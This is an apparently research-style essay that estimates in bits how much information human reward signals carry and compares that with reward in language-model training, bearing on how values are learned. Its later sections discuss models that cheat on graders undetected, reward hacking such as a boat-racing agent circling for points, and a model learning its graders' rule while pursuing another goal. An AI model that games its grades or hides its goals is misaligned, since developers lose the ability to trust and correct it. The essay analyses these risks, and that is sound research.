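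The senses could deliver far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit 270 bits a second, and that the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this signal before sending it down the optic nerve. If each of the nerve's million fibres fires 50 times a second and each pulse carries 2 bits, the nerve's capacity is 100 million bits a second. Other estimates of what it usually carries are 1 to 10 million. Sensory input of a billion bits a second is 100 million times the 10 bits a second of behaviour, a ratio Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

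The gap between the eye and the nerves for innate signals is much smaller when both are measured by capacity. Together, the nerves for innate signals could carry 11 million bits a second, about a ninth as much as one optic nerve. Even this fraction may be too low, because the estimates assume 100 bits a second per optic nerve fibre but only 10 per pain fibre. The body therefore has substantial wiring for pain and other internal signals, but most of these nerves carry little new information for most of the day.

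### Objections to the figure

The main dispute is about what Zheng and Meister leave out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of *The New York Times* that the argument was convincing for conscious tasks but ignored the unconscious control of standing and walking. Including that control could raise the rate considerably. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later published an objection in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which Cook (2026) cites as an example of the reaction in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*.

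In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle roughly estimates the missing part, counting about 465 bits a second to describe the body's posture. Angle wrote this for Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in high rates. Still, it is plausible that the body does more than 10 bits a second of useful work, for example when a waiter carries four plates through a crowd.

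Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains how both sides could be right. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn. Trained movements and sensory feedback handle the dozens of small adjustments of grip, muscles and joints that each turn also needs. The 10 bits cover only the choices. Jiang also notes that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that never reaches behaviour, and that the size of this stream is an open question.

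Zheng and Meister anticipate one version of the objection, that the brain stores a great deal from the senses without the person noticing. They answer with an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edge orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if the cortex learned the new range perfectly, it gained only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

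This answer is strong for simple regularities that hold throughout a scene, but weaker for the many particular things people learn to see, such as the faces of everyone at school. Even so, 10 bits a second would leave plenty of room for these over a childhood. The answer also shows that event information can far exceed absorbed information, since a kitten's eyes send an enormous amount of data in the weeks it takes to learn those 2 bits.

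Zheng's page about the paper links to the pair's responses to comments on an early draft, but not to any published reply to Sauerbrei and Pruszynski.

Reward is a small share of the information a person uses, whichever side of this dispute is right. If a person uses 10 bits a second, the middle estimate of reward is about one part in 500 of that. If Angle's 465 bits a second is closer to the truth, reward is about one part in 25,000. The critics argue for a larger figure for everything else the brain does, which would make reward's share even smaller.

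### Synapses, seconds and memory

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has used the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, to argue for a much higher rate of learning. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds. To give each synapse something to learn from, the brain would need about 100,000 pieces of information a second. Rewards and spoken corrections cannot supply nearly that much, so Hinton concludes that the brain must learn mostly by finding patterns in what it senses.

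Under the 3-bit guess, reward would supply only one bit for every 33,000 that Hinton's argument requires, and under the middle estimate only one for every 5 million. If the argument is right, human learning is much like LeCun's cake, in which reward is the cherry and supplies a very small share of the information.

But the argument assumes that the brain needs a separate piece of information for every synapse. Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that most of the brain's capacity may be spare. They estimate that the brain could store up to 50 terabytes at 5 bits per synapse. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. On these figures, the brain could store about 10,000 times as much information as genes and experience could supply, so learning would not have to overcome a shortage of data.

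Zheng and Meister's estimate of information intake may be too low, since it rests on the disputed figure of 10 bits a second. Even so, a count of synapses shows only how much a brain could hold, not how much it takes in.

Thomas Landauer tried to avoid this difficulty by measuring what people remember. *How Much Do People Remember* (Landauer, 1986) used several methods, including measuring how quickly people take information into long-term memory and how quickly they lose it. The estimates were around 10^9 bits for a normal adult, or about 125 megabytes. Merkle points out in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory* that this approach doesn't require guessing how many synapses contribute to memory. Landauer speculated that having far more hardware than stored facts helps people retrieve those facts flexibly.

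Spread over 1.7 billion waking seconds, 10^9 bits is about 0.6 bits a second. This is well below the 10 bits a second that people can manage at their best, in tasks such as memorising packs of cards. One would expect a lower lifetime average, since people spend little of their lives on such tasks and forget much of what they take in.

Landauer's total probably misses some kinds of learning. In a mailing-list exchange about the size of human memory, *The Jaguar Supercomputer* (Luke, 2009) quotes Matt Mahoney's explanation that the total comes from recall tests with words, pictures, numbers and music. Such tests don't capture how the visual system learned to detect edges and movement. They may also miss much of what reward teaches. A woman who feels queasy at the sight of oysters has learned from reward even if she can't recall the meal that caused the queasiness. Landauer (1988) stresses the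 figure's limited purpose in his title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

The estimate is still a useful check on the 3-bit guess. That guess implies 5 billion bits of reward in a lifetime, five times what Landauer thinks an adult remembers. Both could be true, but only if people absorb just a small part of the reward information they receive, or store most of it in ways that recall tests cannot detect.

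### Reward's share

The table compares the information people get from reward with each of these figures for everything else they take in. The last row gives the equivalent comparison for a language model.

| Compared with | Lifetime bits | Reward's share, middle estimate | Reward's share, 3-bit guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one optic nerve | 170 million billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 33 million |
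| Hinton's one bit per synapse | 100,000 billion | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Behaviour at 10 bits a second | 17 billion | 1 in 500 | 3 in 10 |
| Landauer's estimate of memory | 1 billion | 1 in 30 | 5 times as much |
| Pretraining, for 10 million grades | 30,000 billion | 1 in 3 million | – |

No row for people is exactly comparable to the row for the model. The figure for pretraining measures how surprising text is to a model that has already learned to predict much of it. The equivalent for a person would be how surprising everything they see, hear and feel is to their brain. Nobody knows that number, but it must be below the capacity of the sensory nerves. It is probably above 10 bits a second, at least while a person is busy with something new, because people cannot act on information that never reached them.

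Under the middle estimate, reward supplies between one part in 500 and one part in 5 billion of a person's information. The high estimate raises the upper end to about 1.5%. Hinton's argument and the language model both give a ratio of 1 in 3 million, but this is a coincidence, since Hinton's ratio comes from the number of synapses and the language model's comes from the length of a training text.

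In Landauer's row, reward has a larger share, about 3%, but this figure compares the reward information people receive with the knowledge they keep. If they keep only a tenth of the reward information, its share falls to 0.3%. Reward is a large part of what people use only if we combine the 3-bit guess with the 10 bits of behaviour, and most of those 3 bits probably came through the senses.

By one rough estimate, people learn nearly 2,000 bits a day about their native language until they are 18. At the middle estimate of 1,100 bits a day for reward of every kind, reward could not have supplied all of that knowledge, even if children absorbed every bit and every bit concerned language. The high estimate of 8,900 bits a day would be enough, but more than half of those bits would come from changes in things like hunger and body temperature, which contain no information about grammar.

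## What a small circuit with a long reward stream implies for learned values

Reward could not have taught a child Finnish grammar, but it might teach values, because it marks things as good or bad. A lifetime of rewards might shape values through the volume of rewards or through the rule that produces them. Knowing how long that rule is helps distinguish these two possibilities.

### The length of the rule

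The genome limits how large the innate reward function can be. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the sequence, which lowers the limit to around 600 million bits. Those bits also have to specify the liver, the eyes and the parts of the brain that learn, so the innate reward function must take up much less.

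Byrnes's guesses are far lower. In one online exchange he guessed that the whole function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, and in another, perhaps thousands. The higher guess fits better with his estimate that compassion and related feelings alone take hundreds of lines. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 500 lines take 160,000 bits.

Pseudocode also leaves out whatever its words stand for. Even a crude template for recognising a smile, with 50 by 50 dots in 16 shades of grey, would take 10,000 bits, the same as 31 lines of pseudocode. But text is repetitive, and a good compression program could make the lines several times shorter.

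Maps of brain cells offer some evidence for a longer rule. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discuss recent atlases that sort mouse neurons into thousands of types by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons but relatively few of the types. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko argue that these regions serve as a reward function with many separate parts, and compare them to tax software, in which every exception needs its own lines of code.

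Some groups of cells seem to produce specific drives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups can cause thirst, itch, nausea or a hunger for air. People have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity during electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus.

But the number of cell types is a weak measure of bits. The same regions also control breathing and swallowing, and swallowing requires coordinating dozens of muscles while keeping food out of the airway. Chen and Macosko count swallowing as one of hundreds of inborn patterns of behaviour, many of which need not involve reward at all. The retina also has dozens of cell types, and it produces no rewards.

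The wiring between cell types would be a better guide than the number of types, but nobody has mapped it in enough detail. If there are 3,000 types and each connects to ten others, there are 30,000 connections. Each connection takes 11.6 bits to identify the partner and another 4 to set one of 16 strengths, so the wiring comes to about 470,000 bits. With the same 3,000 types, the total falls to 47,000 bits if only a tenth of the wiring serves reward, and rises to 4.7 million if each type has 100 partners and all the wiring serves reward.

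The preprint is also not independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing, although he did not contribute to the atlases.

The number of signals that inborn circuits send is another reason to expect a long rule. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes suggests that each of the brain's hundreds or thousands of thought assessors learns from a different signal. If 1,000 signals needed five lines each, the total would be 5,000 lines. But many of these signals control things like saliva, goosebumps or stress hormones and do not mark anything as good or bad. Asterisk also mentions that evolution may have built specific cost functions (scores that learning tries to lower) to train different parts of the cortex. These would add to the inborn instructions, but not to the reward function in the narrow sense.

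| Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|
| The whole genome | 6 billion |
| The part that natural selection preserves | 600 million |
| 5,000 lines of pseudocode | 1.6 million |
| 3,000 cell types with ten partners each | 470,000 |
| 500 lines of pseudocode | 160,000 |
| 50 lines of pseudocode | 16,000 |

The evidence is thin, but the rule seems most likely to be between 100,000 and a few million bits long. The middle estimate of a lifetime's reward was 32 million bits, which is probably at least several times the length of the rule, and perhaps hundreds of times.

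### What rewards can teach about the rule

When a learner can sense everything that an inborn circuit responds to, its rewards can teach it no more than the length of the circuit's rule. Three steps show why:

1. List every rule the circuit might follow. If a rule takes L bits to describe, give it a starting probability of 2^−L, so that shorter rules are more likely.
2. Each reward eliminates the rules that predicted something else. A reward that carries k bits of surprise leaves only 2^−k of the probability that remained.
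3. The true rule always predicts correctly, so nothing ever eliminates it. The remaining probability therefore cannot fall below 2^−L, and the surprises cannot add up to more than L bits.

For example, suppose a creature eats berries and can sense whether each berry is sweet and whether its own body is hungry. There are four combinations, and its circuit could send "good" or nothing in each, which makes 16 possible rules. If all are equally likely, specifying one takes 4 bits.

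| Berry | State of the creature | Circuit sends | Possible rules left | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Hungry | Good | 8 | 1 |
| Not sweet | Hungry | Nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Sweet | Full | Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Not sweet | Full | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| All later berries | Either | As predicted | 1 | 0 |

After eating four berries, a creature knows that sweet things are good when it is hungry. The next hundred thousand berries may keep it alive, but their rewards will teach it nothing more about that rule.

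The limit is higher when the circuit responds to something the learner cannot sense:

total surprise ≤ length of the rule + surprise in the hidden facts

This version holds on average. Suppose the berries come in 32 kinds, each as likely to be poisonous as not. The creature already knows that poison makes it feel sick, but it can't see or taste the poison. Learning which kinds are poisonous adds 32 bits, for a total of 36. If instead an undetectable mould grew on half of all berries at random, feeling sick or well after each berry would give the creature one new bit for as long as it kept eating, but none of those bits would help it choose the next berry.

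A child is much less efficient than this ideal learner, which considers every possible rule and never forgets. A toddler who has enjoyed one sweet fruit may have to learn separately that the next one is enjoyable. The limit shows how much can be learned from the rewards, but not how many rewards a real brain needs to learn it.

Over a human lifetime, the limit affects some channels much more than others. Taste and social cues account for about 15 million of the 32 million bits in the middle estimate. Once the tongue has detected sugar or the eyes have seen a smile, the rewards can add only information about the parts of the rule that deal with taste and company. Signals from inside the body account for another 16 million bits and do reveal hidden facts, such as a falling blood sugar level, but these facts have little to do with whether someone grows up honest.

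The limit supports the optimists' case. If a rule of 160,000 bits underlies human values, then 160,000 bits of perfectly informative feedback could in principle identify it. That is only 3% of the maximum DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received in its training run. Developers would still need graders that followed the rule, which nobody can yet write down. The model would also have to adopt the rule as its own, since it could learn exactly what its graders reward and use that knowledge to pursue some other goal.

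### Graders with an answer key

The same test gives a different result for a language model that practises maths. The checking program is short because it only compares the model's answer with the correct one. But it also contains the correct answer to every problem, and the model has no access to these answers.

Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify. An answer key for 10,000 such problems is about 100,000 bits long, about the length of 300 lines of pseudocode. The Thinking Machines run used about 10,000 problems, and its grades could carry at most 320,000 bits. If the answers were like AIME's, the grades could carry no more than the roughly 100,000 bits in the key, however many more attempts the model made.

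Unlike the poison in a berry, the answer to a maths problem follows from what the learner is given, so a learner with unlimited computing power could work out every answer without any grades. For a real model that can't yet solve the problem, the answer key does contain new information, but much of it is useless elsewhere because the answer to one problem rarely helps with the next. The model benefits mainly because methods that work on one problem often work on others.

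Inborn reward circuits have no answer key for the situations a child will meet. A circuit may respond to a smile, but no gene encodes whether a particular friend is lying or whether a stranger deserves trust. A maths grader with an answer key can therefore supply more outside knowledge than a reward circuit of similar length.

Grades for manners are more like inborn rewards. If a grader judges only what the model can see in its own answer, such as politeness, the limit is again the length of the grading rule. Millions of extra attempts might make the model more consistently polite, but they would contain no further information about what the grader wants. (The rule may be very long if the grader is itself a large neural network.)

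### One bit that reverses everything

A short reward function can have a large effect on learned values. Byrnes argues this using AlphaZero, whose one-line reward function leads to a learned value function containing millions of bits. Reversing the sign of the reward takes one bit, but a program trained from scratch with the reversed sign would try to get itself checkmated and would have very different preferences about almost every position. Byrnes thinks a newborn with a different innate reward function would likewise grow into an adult with very different preferences, however short the function is.

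A critic who debated this with Byrnes online accepted the chess example but called it unrepresentative. The critic thinks that brains are fairly robust to changes in their reward functions and that what they learn from matters more. The critic suggested that someone who could control all of a sociopath's experiences could give the sociopath much better values. Both sides agreed that the innate function is simple, but they disagreed about whether many other simple functions would work about as well, as the optimists' argument requires.

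The example refutes any argument that a short rule can't matter much, though the critic is right that a complete reversal is an extreme case. If AlphaZero got 0.01 for a draw instead of 0, it would probably play much the same chess. Byrnes gives a human example, the high-functioning sociopaths he has known. They can say correctly what is honourable or fair, but it doesn't motivate them, and he infers that their inborn social drives differ from other people's. This evidence is anecdotal, and he can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that knowing what other people value is not enough to make someone share those values.

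In 2019, OpenAI reported that a coding error had reversed the sign of the reward while it was training a language model on human ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. Although its aims had changed completely, it still wrote the fluent English it had learned from human writing, partly because the same error also reversed a second term in the training.

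Chess knowledge might similarly survive a reversal, because players have to understand threats whether they want to win or lose. But reward also affects what a learner sees. Two programs that are both rewarded for losing will play strange games and learn about positions that ordinary players never reach. A child who finds company rewarding spends more time with people and learns more about them. A few bits of reward can therefore influence which of the many bits from the senses a learner receives.

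### Values that genes cannot point to

Pope and Turner describe human values as collections of habits of thought. Each habit is active in certain situations, and they all grow out of crude inborn reward circuitry. Turner's main argument is that genes can't refer to concepts the brain hasn't learned yet.

The concept of death, like the idea of a colleague's respect, probably involves different neurons in each person, so genes could not connect it to a fear circuit in advance. Turner thinks the same is true of thoughts about cheating on a partner or about who has higher status. By contrast, the nerve cells that leave the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a circuit that detects cute faces.

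Learned concepts may also end up in predictable places, as simple edge detectors do in the visual cortex. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in a blind child, yet blind people also care about others. In his latest revision, Turner gave a 3% chance that genes can access several such concepts.

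Others think evolution found ways around the problem. In imprinting, a crude inborn detector picks out a young bird's mother well enough to train a learned detector, which then takes over. Systems that regulate the body also evolved before complex brains, so the learning parts of the brain could attach their concepts to existing signals such as hunger. Thought assessors would be another way. If any of these works, genes can influence how people feel about abstract things, though still through learning.

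Byrnes accepts much of this account, although he doubts that the inborn circuitry is crude and would call most of these values "desires". He points out that nobody has 5,000 genes for 5,000 likings such as his own for a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani. He guesses that listing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions of lines. At 320 bits a line, even a million lines would come to 320 million bits, ten times the middle estimate of the information in a lifetime's reward. If he is roughly right, most of the detail in people's desires must come from what they have seen and heard.

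### The objection from twins

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that Pope and Turner attribute too little to genes. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies of 17,804 traits. The average heritability was 0.49, which means that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. Growing up in the same household typically had a negligible effect. Researchers have also found political, religious and moral attitudes to be moderately heritable.

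Heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up.

But heritability can't show how a value forms. Moore and Shenk (2016) point out that it describes variation across a population, not the causes within any one person. In a village where every child hears only Finnish, the children speak Finnish because of their upbringing, yet differences in upbringing explain none of the variation in native language because there is none.

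In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that heritable personalities are what we should expect if people learn their preferences from inborn rewards. People inherit slightly different reward functions, and over the years each person settles into the habits that suit theirs. This takes time, which would explain why heritability rises with age. A girl whose inborn rewards would make strict authority appealing may not find this out until she leaves home and meets people who argue for it. A commenter on the post adds that genes could also act less directly. Someone whose genes make them small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, and could become anxious through ordinary learning.

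Miller's evidence is consistent with a short reward function and suggests that small differences in it matter. If the strength of a drive has 16 possible settings, recording one person's setting takes only 4 bits, but that setting could affect the person's choices for 80 years.

### Parents, developers and inner rewards

To explain why the household has only a weak effect on children's values, Byrnes compares the reward a child gets from enjoying defiant thoughts with the praise parents give for obedience. The inner reward might come 3,000 times a day, and the praise a few times. The inner reward also always feels good and arrives exactly when the child has the thought. The child may not even like the praise, and because parents can't see what the child is thinking, they may praise a child who has only avoided getting caught.

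Pope and Belrose compare developers to the inborn circuitry, but a developer who grades finished answers is in some ways closer to the parents. One grade after 10,000 tokens doesn't show which part of the reasoning led to it, and a model that cheats without getting caught may receive full marks. The developer has one advantage over the parents, because the training program changes the model's weights after every useful grade, whether or not the model "likes" it. A developer could also grade the reasoning, though the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer.

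### The case for prediction

Some writers attribute human values mostly to prediction. In one account, values are mainly concepts that people absorb from language and culture, with only a loose connection to inborn drives. People with enough food and a safe home rarely get strong inborn rewards, so learned ideas must guide most of their choices.

The small share of reward in what people take in seems to support this account, but the account assumes that inborn reward is mostly about physical needs. If company and smiles are also innate rewards, people whose physical needs are met still get a steady supply. Twin studies also pose a problem for the account, because siblings hear the same stories and opinions at home, yet this has little effect on most adult traits. But twin studies can't detect the effects of a culture that everyone in the study shares, and those effects could be large. Byrnes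 himself notes how quickly American opinion on gay marriage has changed, and genes could not have changed nearly that fast.

A similar argument about language models is based on how often training scores the model. Pretraining scores it on every token. If reinforcement learning gives one score for every 1,000 tokens, it would have to make up 99.9% of training to shape the model as much as pretraining does.

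Someone replied that the training after pretraining must have a large effect, because current models have noticeably different personas and write much better code than one would expect from imitating their training text. This is a good objection to using the count as a measure of influence. It is weaker as evidence about reward, because developers also show models examples of the answers they want, and some of the difference in personas may come from those examples.

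### When more reward makes things worse

A longer reward stream isn't always better. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that continued learning brings a learner's desires ever closer to its actual reward function, including any mistakes in it. Chen and Macosko mention an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups because this scored more than winning the race. They compare this to people's taste for refined sugar.

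This raises a puzzle about people, who have decades to discover that they can often get away with selfishness. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody would know he had done it. He would refuse, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad.

His explanation is that the learned predictor behind compassion updates only when other people are present, so even many private thoughts about distant suffering never train it to predict that such suffering has no consequences. A model graded only on visible results has no equivalent protection, so training makes cheating more likely whenever cheating gets a good grade.

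If these hypothetical circuits exist, people stay compassionate partly because their brains ignore some opportunities to learn. This effect doesn't depend on how much reward they get. Developers could copy it by pausing some kinds of learning, or they could stop training early. Byrnes, who doesn't claim to have a solution, warns that stopping too soon is also risky, because the model's desires may then depend on the order of its experiences or generalize badly to new situations.

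### Which versions of the analogy survive

Some versions of the optimists' analogy do not depend on how many rewards people get. A short inborn rule can lead to detailed values in a learner that gets most of its knowledge through its senses, whether the circuit fires once a day or ten times a second. Reward can also steer a learner while being a small part of what it takes in, since even the high estimate puts reward at about 1.5% of the information people use.

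Childhood offers little evidence that a few rewards are enough, because children receive innate signals all day and continue to receive them as adults. Many of these signals may be redundant, as most of the creature's berries were, so fewer might be enough. No one has tested this by raising a child with fewer. People born without pain come closest, but they still get signals from taste, hunger and company.

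Childhood is also a poor model for training that gives a single grade after each long task. Innate rewards come much sooner after the thoughts and actions that produce them. Parents often do judge only results, but they seem to have limited influence on what their children value as adults.

The most doubtful version of the claim is that almost any simple reward function would produce decent values. If Byrnes is right about the length of the human reward function, humans show that at least one simple function often does. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust that function, and changing a single bit can be disastrous.

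Evidence from childhood can't show whether a little reward after pretraining could pick out a good concept that a model already has, because children get rewards from the first day, while they are still learning what the world contains. The rats that suddenly wanted salt are a closer match, because they had already learned what the lever meant. But they were born with the rule that made the lever attractive, whereas developers have to convey their rule through grades. If honest work and undetected cheating get the same grades, even a million grades contain no information about which of the two the developers want. A single task that only the honest answer passes would provide some.
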